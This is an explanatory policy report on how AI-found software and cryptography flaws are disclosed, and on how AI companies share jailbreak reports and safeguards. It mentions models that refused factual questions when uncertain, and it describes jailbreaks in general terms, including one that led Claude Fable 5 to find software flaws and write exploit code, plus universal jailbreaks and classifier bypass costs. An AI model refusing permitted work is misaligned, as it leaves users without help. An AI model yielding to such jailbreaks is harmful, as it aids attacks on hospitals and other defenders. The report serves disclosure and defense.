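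### OpenAI's access program and disclosure plan

OpenAI argued from the start for wider access than Glasswing offered. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's April plan proposed giving advanced models to trusted defenders under tighter controls instead of restricting them to a small group of approved organizations. OpenAI's *Daybreak* states, "Frontier defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in the hands of a few."

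In practice, the two companies' programs are similar. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has several levels, and OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to users with approved purposes, such as testing whether an exploit works. OpenUK, which promotes open technology in Britain, notes that OpenAI decides who gets access at its own discretion, based on an applicant's identity, purpose and ability. Anthropic has since moved toward OpenAI's approach by letting security teams apply for different levels of access.

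OpenAI has also proposed an order for telling people about critical flaws in widely used software. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, the plan grew out of a two-month response to flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. It has five stages:

1. Maintainers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix, using AI models to look for ways around it.
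2. Affected organizations get early notice. A security company, for example, can prepare a filter that blocks the attack.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Maintainers tell more software distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

Who hears early about a flaw depends on how many others an organization protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The same criteria apply to all comparable organizations, and the maintainers make the final decision. This is fairer than using a company's list of favored customers. But OpenAI has not decided how long each stage should last and has asked maintainers, researchers and operators for advice. Delay is risky because someone else may find the same flaw. In the PHP case, the security company Wiz independently found both flaws, including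 one that the startup Calif had found with an OpenAI model.

A hospital would probably hear about a flaw at the fourth or fifth stage, after governments. US officials would therefore know about an unpatched flaw in websites worldwide before most of the people running them did.

### Early access for the US government

Governments may also get the models before other defenders do. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, federal agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The program is voluntary,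 and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory license for new models.

Federal agencies could use those 30 days to patch their own networks and judge how dangerous the model is. But if defenders' head start over attackers is about six months, other defenders could lose a sixth of it while they wait. They lose less if the developer needs the time for its own testing anyway.

The NSA could also use the model to find new flaws for spying. Flaws that its staff discover would normally go to the VEP board, which could decide to keep them secret. Early access meant for defense could therefore add to the government's offensive tools. The order allows conditions on how officials use a model, so a developer could ask them to report every flaw they find to the software's maker. But the order does not require this, and a company may find it hard to insist when the same government can restrict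 its exports.

### Whether agencies could keep flaws sent to Gold Eagle

The order also created a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds, which the government launched on July 14 as Gold Eagle. The Treasury runs it with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). It checks reports that companies submit voluntarily, tries to keep teams from searching the same code, and helps get patches to those who need them. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) says that the system passes selected reports to VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC coordinates disclosure with software makers.

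Companies might worry that an agency would keep a report from the maker and use the flaw for spying. The order and the launch announcement by the White House (2026) don't explicitly allow this, but they also don't limit what agencies may do with a report or mention the VEP. The order gives the clearinghouse only defensive tasks, though it directs the Treasury to consult the NSA in setting up the clearinghouse. In CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, officials discussed finding and patching flaws but not offensive use.

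The law firm K&L Gates reported that, as of July 29, the government had not published rules on the confidentiality of reports. It also noted that CERT/CC is part of a research center that the Department of War sponsors, and that such centers must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. Companies therefore can't assume that the military won't see what they submit. But the military could see a report without blocking its delivery, and CERT/CC has coordinated disclosure since 1988.

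An agency could not keep a flaw to itself if the finder had also told the software's maker, as Anthropic does with open-source projects. It would have more opportunity to do so with flaws that Gold Eagle's own scans found, or with reports still waiting for review. Even a few weeks' notice before a patch could be enough for an intelligence operation. However, if one case of offensive use became known, companies might stop reporting flaws, and the clearinghouse depends on their trust, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. Officials therefore have a practical reason to rule out offensive use publicly.

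Theft is a danger even if officials behave well. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive in August that a central collection of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target", because hackers could steal from one database instead of breaking into more than a thousand projects and companies. She thought the clearinghouse could be valuable if it removed duplicates and false alarms before they reached maintainers, but she doubted that CERT/CC had enough analysts. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for it and wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead.

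### Who outside the United States got access

Several US allies received early access, but most other countries did not. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), by June Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, Anthropic had offered the European Union access, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its cyber model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had joined the program. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* also named the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom.

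The June restriction then showed that foreign users had access only as long as Washington allowed it. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* reported that Anthropic paused its rollout after the decision to bar foreign nationals. When access returned, Anthropic's announcement mentioned only US organizations, so a foreign utility that had joined weeks earlier may have waited longer than American ones.

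A government might exclude foreign users because it can't easily vet them and fears that one will pass the model's abilities to a hostile state. But this protection may not last long. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to develop similar models in just under a year, if it doesn't have them already. A hospital in an excluded country would then face attackers with these tools, perhaps before it has had access to them itself.

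Excluded countries still benefit when someone else patches software they use. For example, Anthropic's public list includes a serious flaw in DHIS2, an open-source health information system that many poorer countries rely on. But excluded countries don't get this benefit for software that only local companies make and no Glasswing partner scans. Those companies have the strongest claim to access, because nobody with the model is likely to check their software for them.

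### Gatekeeping and commercial advantage

Critics also object that private companies choose who gets protection first. Even maintainers of essential software can have trouble getting access. Stenberg signed a contract to use Mythos, waited for weeks, and then accepted an offer for someone else to run the scan. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support restricted access, concede that it divides defenders into haves and have-nots and makes a company's claims about its model hard to verify.

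R Street argues that defenders have a better strategy than restricting the best tools, since the basic task is still to find and patch flaws. But immediate release would give attackers the same tools on the same day, before maintainers had patched the flaws they already knew about. If companies must choose who gets access first, they can make the choice less arbitrary by publishing their criteria, explaining refusals and hearing appeals, much as IBBIS does for its DNA screening data. Anthropic itself has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over projects like Glasswing.

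Early access to a model won't help a small hospital that has nobody to run it. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that hospitals and utilities often have old systems and too few security staff, and that security companies have little reason to build products for them. Such a hospital mostly needs its suppliers to have access, and then needs help installing their patches. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals, which is closer to what hospitals need than free use of a model.

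Staged access can also give the chosen companies an advantage over competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and had Mythos from the first day, while smaller rivals did not. In August, Anthropic said it was working with its partners to build Mythos into their products, and SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI lets selected security companies do the same with its model. This is a quick way to reach hospitals that already use those products. Anthropic has also invited other security companies to register their interest. But while a partner needs early access to repair its own software, it doesn't need a head start on new products. A developer could let partners start repairs at once and let all vetted security companies start building products on the same later date.

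Anthropic also benefits from restricting Mythos, because scarcity attracts attention and large customers. It has widened access and lowered prices since April, which suggests that it was not simply trying to keep the model scarce. But a company would also do this as rivals released similar models, so it doesn't prove that preventing misuse was Anthropic's main motive.

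## The 2026 cryptography findings

In December 2026 the US government and eight large technology companies urged organizations to replace much of their encryption, without revealing which methods were weak or why. AI models had found flaws in some of the mathematics that protects websites, bank logins and hospital records. This is the hardest recent test of withholding. The defense was safe to share with everyone, but replacing the vulnerable systems will take years, and until then anyone who learns how to exploit the flaws could attack them.

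### What the companies and agencies have stated

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not make clear whether both had found the same weakness.

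Three days earlier, on December 2, the NSA had advised the owners of National Security Systems, which carry classified or other sensitive military and intelligence information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and digital signatures based on mathematical problems that experts don't expect even a quantum computer to solve quickly. The standards published by NIST, the US standards institute, use different mathematics from RSA and elliptic curves, the two main methods that protect the web today.

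The NSA's release, quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, gave two reasons for haste: the existing worry about quantum computers, and discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office also said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call the same day.

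### What unnamed sources report

The joint statement does not mention any request to stop research. Journalists citing unnamed sources reported such a request, starting with the New York Times on December 3. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA asked the two companies to halt the work and leave any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

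In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that private talks had been under way since the summer. At least three companies had told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two sources who said the NSA was considering requiring that it be shown any significant AI-assisted code-breaking result first. Other proposals would require security clearances for sensitive work and limit how commercial users can apply AI models to cryptography. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

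The accounts also differ on who paused.

| Account | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement (Anthropic) | No pause mentioned | No pause mentioned | Did not sign |
| New York Times (Faisal) | The NSA asked it to pause | The NSA asked it to pause | Not named |
| Axios (VandeHei) | Officials asked, unclear whether it paused | Officials asked, unclear whether it paused | Officials asked, unclear whether it paused |
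| Reuters (Geo News) | Paused, since October according to one source | Paused | At a standstill since November |

The dates are also hard to reconcile. In Faisal's summary, the request came "in recent weeks", but one of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to discussing the matter openly. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and "who sees what when", but he did not confirm a pause in the remarks Reuters quoted.

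### What became public and what stayed secret

By December 7 the public knew that:

- AI models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some cryptography in current use
- the weaknesses had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards
- the companies and the government saw no immediate threat
- organizations should move to the new standards, starting with a list of the methods they use now and of the equipment they cannot patch

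The companies and agencies had not disclosed:

- which algorithms are weak
- how the models found the weaknesses, or how an attack would work
- exactly when the companies made the discoveries
- whether an attack needs a quantum computer, and what it would cost

The advice gave outsiders clues. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda noticed which algorithms the NSA told operators to remove. He inferred that someone may have found a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than most people do. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

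These clues could be misleading. The guidance did not state that the listed algorithms were weak, and the NSA does not approve any of them for National Security Systems anyway. But browser makers are already taking action on elliptic curves. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Google Chrome will stop trusting certificate issuers' P-256 keys on March 15, 2027.

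There is therefore a much stronger case for keeping the method secret than the algorithm's name. Mathematicians have studied elliptic curves for decades, so an attacker who knows only that P-256 is weak still has a very hard problem to solve. News that a solution exists would encourage more people to try, but the warning has already had most of that effect. If the guesses about P-256 are right, attackers already know where to look, and official silence mostly deprives careful operators of confirmation. If they are wrong, operators may be replacing the wrong systems first.

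### Two findings that companies announced openly

Google DeepMind made a different choice a month earlier. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026), AI agents guided by human experts found both weaknesses within weeks. One makes it possible to get around older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring keys in bulk, which means finding the secret prime numbers used to make each key.

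Google DeepMind could name the affected system with little risk because 1024-bit RSA is already obsolete and its users can switch to longer keys. An announcement mostly gives remaining users another reason to switch. It may still endanger a hospital with an old device that accepts only short keys, but the hospital at least knows which device to disconnect.

On November 30, just before the government's warning, Anthropic also published research on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. It had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the government. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the method weakens that mathematics but poses no practical threat, and that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

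These papers are separate from the secret findings, but they affect the advice because organizations are replacing methods that have an undisclosed weakness with ones that researchers are still testing. Organizations should therefore buy systems whose cryptography they can change again, a property called crypto-agility. The lattice papers also show that Anthropic does not keep every cryptographic finding secret. It published a theoretical result about standards that remain sound in practice, and withheld one that affects "some of the cryptography that protects the internet".

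### Users who cannot move quickly

The AI companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, but most organizations will take much longer. The NSA estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every National Security System, in guidance quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Otto gives the federal deadline as 2030, whereas Matishak and Martin report 2035, with the most important systems due by 2030 or 2031. A hospital with old scanners and a small technical staff may be no faster.

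Users who are slow to replace their devices lose the most from not knowing which algorithms are weak. Suppose a hospital has 600 devices to replace, can replace 20 a month, and has 120 that use the weak algorithm. If it knew which ones, it could replace them all in six months. If it replaced devices in an arbitrary order, it would reach only about 24 of the weak ones in that time, leaving about 96 exposed. The hospital has to replace all 600 eventually, so secrecy affects only the order, but the order matters a great deal when the work takes two and a half years.

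Anthropic and OpenAI don't have this problem, because they know what their models found. Cloudflare, which received a briefing, has moved its target up from 2029 to 2027. So the organizations with the most engineers also have the best information about what to fix first.

Vague warnings can also do damage. The announcement triggered a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Soghoian fears a rushed version of the Y2K repairs, in which updates made without years of planning and testing take important systems down. Britain's NCSC tried to prevent this by advising most users to take a "measured approach" while organizations with sensitive data or critical systems move faster. The NSA's guidance also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for equipment that can't yet use the new standards. That advice helps users who can't upgrade quickly and reveals little to attackers.

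### Traffic recorded now and decrypted later

A software patch protects a machine from the day someone installs it, but new encryption cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied. The NSA states that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt when they can. Anyone who later learns how to break the old encryption may be able to read that data.

An encrypted message stays private only if no attacker learns how to break the encryption before the message stops being sensitive. If a hospital takes three years to migrate to new encryption and its records must stay private for 20 years, the last record it sends under the old encryption must stay safe until 23 years from now. An attack is very unlikely to stay secret that long when two companies have separately found weaknesses within months. Secrecy can protect a password that someone will change next month, but it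 only postpones the harm to medical records. Migrating sooner protects them better, because each month saved means one month less of recorded traffic that attackers could later read.

This favors warning people early and keeping the method secret afterward. Signatures are different, because a forged signature is useful only while someone still trusts the old key. Once every browser rejects P-256 keys, for example, publishing a way to forge signatures with them would do little harm to web users. But publishing a way to decrypt old traffic would expose every surviving recording, even after everyone had migrated. The usual practice of publishing details soon after a fix therefore doesn't suit an attack on encryption.

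### Foreign users and the NSA's own interests

The NSA gave Britain an early briefing. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, confirming that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Other allies may have been briefed too. But all eight companies that endorsed the warning are American, and a bank or software maker in India probably had only the public advice to act on.

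Foreign users have a reason to be wary of such advice. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) recount how Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the NSA had subverted a NIST standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, which made it easy to decrypt communications that people thought were secure. Some governments and companies then wanted their own standards, but no credible alternative to NIST has emerged. Foreign users have some reassurance because the post-quantum standards are public and researchers outside the US government, including Anthropic's, keep testing them, but they cannot check the claim that the older methods are weak.

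The NSA may also benefit from delay. If the companies have given it the method, it may be able to read foreign traffic until the targets migrate, depending on the resources an attack requires. A right to see findings first would give it this opportunity with every new discovery. Soghoian also raises the possibility that the agency, which employs many mathematicians, already knew of the weaknesses and exploited them. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is slight evidence against this, though the NSA might not have told even Britain.

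The agency's conduct in December is better evidence. It urged operators to abandon the older methods, and according to VandeHei it did so sooner than the companies had expected. An agency that mainly wanted to keep reading traffic would have stayed silent. The government may still have waited before issuing the warning, but outsiders can't calculate how long because the companies have not said when they made their discoveries.

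### Whether to slow the research

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials worry that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. AI companies are responsible for their own security, and a thief who copied a nearly finished attack would save years of effort. On this view, a pause limits what could be stolen.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued the opposite in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She favors careful disclosure but not slower research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Soghoian made the argument more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's article in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused.

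The timing supports Goldwasser. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that holds for cryptography, which is uncertain, a pause of nearly two months has used up about two-thirds of the lead. Chinese researchers have presumably not paused. American companies could also lose some of their foreign experts because of the proposed clearances. The second source said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose access to it.

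Theft is still a serious risk, but it calls for better security more than an end to the research. A short pause makes sense while a company moves its results to better-protected computers and the government prepares a warning. After that, whether the research continues should depend on what the researchers are attacking. Further attacks on methods that everyone has been told to abandon would help defenders only by showing how urgent it is to switch, and would give thieves more to steal. Attacks on the post-quantum standards, which a pause on all cryptographic research would also stop, are much more useful, because organizations are about to depend on those standards for decades and finding a flaw before installing them is far cheaper.

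### How the VEP would handle the findings

The VEP was not designed for this case, and Soghoian thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. It is not publicly known whether the VEP's board considered the findings.

The board's usual considerations would still be useful. Almost everyone relies on the affected cryptography, an attack could do enormous harm, and two companies' separate discoveries suggest that others will follow. These are strong reasons to disclose, but few flaws could be more useful to an intelligence agency. The board could also have chosen what the government actually did, since its options include giving advice that reduces the danger without revealing the flaw. A formal review would have given votes to the Treasury, on behalf of banks, and to the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, on behalf of industry. If the board kept the details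 secret, it would also have had to reconsider that decision within a year.

Parts of this case fall outside the process. Private companies found the weakness, so the government can't keep it to itself as it could if its own hackers had found it. It can only persuade the companies to stay silent or try to compel them. Reuters notes that a clearance requirement would be the most stringent US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

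Officials also have no single vendor to notify about a weakness in the mathematics behind an elliptic curve. An agency can disclose a flaw in hospital software to one company, which writes a patch before attackers hear of the flaw. NIST can revise its cryptographic standards, but browser makers, certificate issuers, device manufacturers and millions of operators have to make the change, and officials can't tell all of them in confidence.

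Because there was no process, the companies and the government settled the matter in private, and they have announced no date or condition for revealing more. Anthropic sets itself deadlines for publishing ordinary software flaws. For these findings, the two companies could name the weak algorithms once the main browsers and certificate issuers have replaced them. They could keep any method for decrypting old traffic secret for longer.

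## Sharing model safeguards between competing AI companies

AI companies guard against misuse mainly by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by adding classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. A jailbreak, an input that gets past these safeguards, may work on competing companies' models, just as a weakness in a widely used encryption method can affect many companies' products. The person who finds such a jailbreak therefore has no single company to report it to, and each company has to repair its own model.

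Repairs to a model's safeguards are rarely complete. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a model learns the boundary between harmless and dangerous requests from examples, and that no model learns it perfectly. The most worrying jailbreaks are universal ones, which work for many kinds of dangerous request. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had made 198,000 attempts on its latest defenses without finding a universal jailbreak. Testers' methods then improved, and in April Britain's AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

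A stricter classifier catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more legitimate work. Hospital software normally works as before after a patch, but a classifier copied from a rival may stop a company's model from answering a nurse's questions about overdoses. The company therefore has to adjust the classifier to its own users.

### What companies share and what they keep

The main channel between competitors is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, which reported that every member had signed. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

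- vulnerabilities in AI models, including jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

A member may use what it learns only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents.

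All three categories describe dangers, and none covers defenses as such. A member could tell the others about a jailbreak without sharing the classifier that stops it. Members have shared some defenses too. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". It does not give how many reports members sent, how quickly they sent them or which members contributed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had written the previous November that details of how the agreement was used were unclear. The Forum has since reported "concrete safety and security improvements", but outsiders still can't check them.

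Companies also publish some safeguard research. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes the safeguards that its members use or are studying, along with their known limits. Anthropic's papers on its classifiers, from early 2025 and January 2026, explain how to build them, so a competitor can copy the method. But the competitor would have to produce its own training data, because Anthropic does not share the finished classifiers.

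In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear warheads. The agency knows which questions are dangerous but can't publish a list, and Anthropic knows how to train a classifier. Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Forum. Sharing it there makes sense for this subject because few companies could get the expertise alone, and a public version would show attackers what the government worries about.

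That same month, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found some OpenAI models more likely than its own to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when they were uncertain. Such results can show a rival where its model is weak without giving it a way to fix the weakness.

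The research therefore spreads further than the working defenses. A company normally keeps its trained classifiers, the examples it trained them on and its record of what they miss. There are good security reasons to restrict that record, but doing so may slow other companies' adoption of defenses that already exist. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI-testing nonprofit FAR.AI, reports a wide gap between companies. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while those on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defenses that other developers already use.

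SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, does not belong to the Forum, but Google does. Membership alone has evidently not given every member equally strong safeguards. Google may have known about the better defenses and judged that they would block too many harmless requests, or it may have thought an older model needed less protection. The test can't show which explanation is correct.

### Who accepts reports of jailbreaks

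Many jailbreaks come from outside researchers, who often have nowhere to report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from Gartner product lists, searching company websites and bug-reporting platforms. Of these vendors, 36 percent had no way to report a vulnerability, and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. The policies explicitly accepted jailbreak reports in three mentions and excluded them in eight.

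In a study of 264 vendors, 46 clarified how they handle reports of AI flaws, 115 had policies that didn't mention them, and 103 rejected such reports or had no channel for receiving them. Makers of AI models did better than the rest, with only 8 percent lacking a channel. The findings on jailbreaks come from very few policies. Some vendors also build products on other companies' models, which they can't repair.

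Google's policy excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and that a complete fix may be impossible. The first reason makes sense for ordinary bug reports, where the worry is that one customer could get into another's account. But someone who jailbreaks a model to attack a hospital is both the user and the attacker, and the victim may never have used the model. The second reason is true of many jailbreaks, but a company can still make them harder to use and warn other companies.

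A year later, the situation had improved only partly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered researchers a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, researchers had to be accepted into a program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred them from disclosing even jailbreaks it had already fixed without its consent. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that its model would give detailed help with a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

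These nondisclosure agreements also affect competitors because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, they do not clearly allow a researcher to tell a second company that its model has the same weakness. The first company to accept a report can therefore withhold it from every other company, even unintentionally. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids this problem by letting anyone submit without a nondisclosure agreement and letting researchers tell other affected companies.

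Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make such exceptions standard, publish how they grade jailbreaks, and accept reports year-round. They propose that an independent clearinghouse later grade each report, notify all affected companies and the relevant governments at the same time, and allow a limited period for fixes. They model it on CERT/CC's work with software flaws. In July, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that already sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC.

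Like Gold Eagle's store of unpatched flaws, the clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks would tempt thieves. The clearinghouse could reduce that risk by deleting each jailbreak once every affected company has a copy. A fixed publication deadline is also riskier when no complete fix exists. The proposal partly addresses this by letting researchers describe their work only in general terms and keeping the harmful answers and full prompts secret.

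### The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but had much stronger safeguards. Only selected defenders could use Mythos 5. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to CNAS, no government had used such export controls to restrict an AI model before.

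The cause was a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious it was and about how Anthropic responded.

| | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak | Opened the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model | Exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| The evidence | Came from a "highly credible trusted partner" | Consisted only of verbal evidence when the order came |
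| The response | Anthropic brushed off the government's concerns | Anthropic never refused to fix anything |

Most of the administration's account comes from an unnamed senior official and other sources in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The same article quotes a source close to Anthropic, who said officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

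The controls ended on June 30. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the jailbreak had led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Eight other models could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted ordinary coding more often. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

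Anthropic has the better evidence on severity. It named the models that matched Fable 5, and the government accepted a narrow fix without requiring a new model. But Anthropic did the comparison itself, and outsiders can't repeat it without the original report. The company's behavior in the first hours is harder to judge because both accounts come from people with a stake in the answer.

Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Forum's agreement, which covers jailbreaks. Neither company's public account shows whether Amazon used the agreement or whether Anthropic heard about the jailbreak before officials did. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the government removed one company's model but left eight others available that could do the same thing. An agreed way to test a jailbreak on several companies' models might have shown this in a day or two.

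CNAS proposed such a process while Fable 5 was still offline. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. They would then judge how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, whether it works in long tasks as well as single questions, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could obtain the jailbreak. The response could range from a small fix to cutting off public access.

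This would give officials better facts before they act. But while the proposal provides for sharing findings within the government and deciding what to tell the public, it doesn't require officials to warn every company whose model failed. They could give these warnings at the monthly meetings CNAS recommends, though a month is a long time to leave a serious jailbreak unfixed. The NSA's role also raises a familiar problem, because an agency that spies on foreigners might want a jailbreak to keep working on a foreign company's model.

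Companies have begun to write their own scales for grading jailbreaks. In July, Anthropic published a draft that grades cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0, whatever its other scores. The June jailbreak would probably have received a 0, given Anthropic's findings about the other eight models. In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system that also takes into account capability, scope and ease of use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

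Comparing a jailbreak with the tools attackers already have makes sense when deciding whether to shut a model down. But if one careless company's model will help with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a careful company's model scores 0, and each company could then point to the others as a reason not to hurry. Officials should therefore also ask how many models share the weakness, because a jailbreak that works on all of them needs a joint repair even if it adds little to what attackers can get from any one of them.

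### Reasons for keeping safeguards from rivals

A company has a commercial reason to withhold safeguards that customers like from its competitors, a practice called "safety hoarding". But strong safeguards also drive customers away, which gives the company a reason to share them. Anthropic, for example, deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests, knowing this would frustrate users. It would lose fewer of those users if competitors adopted equally strict classifiers.

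Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, is a smaller obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. The Forum spent about a year defining what members could share and setting up legal protections before they signed, and members have shared information since then. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told Congress that companies still need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows. Warning a rival about a jailbreak is unlikely to raise prices or limit customers' choices. An agreement among the leading companies to delay their models, or to make all their classifiers equally strict, would be legally riskier because it could remove choices customers might otherwise have had. Regulators could remove much of the doubt by stating that sharing jailbreak warnings is legal.

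Fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from even accepting a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks might help a plaintiff prove negligence. Passing the report to five competitors creates five more copies of that record. But ignoring a report is also legally risky, since the researcher has a copy and can testify that the company did nothing. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by protecting prompt, good-faith sharing, as long as they do not also protect companies that fail to act on what they learn.

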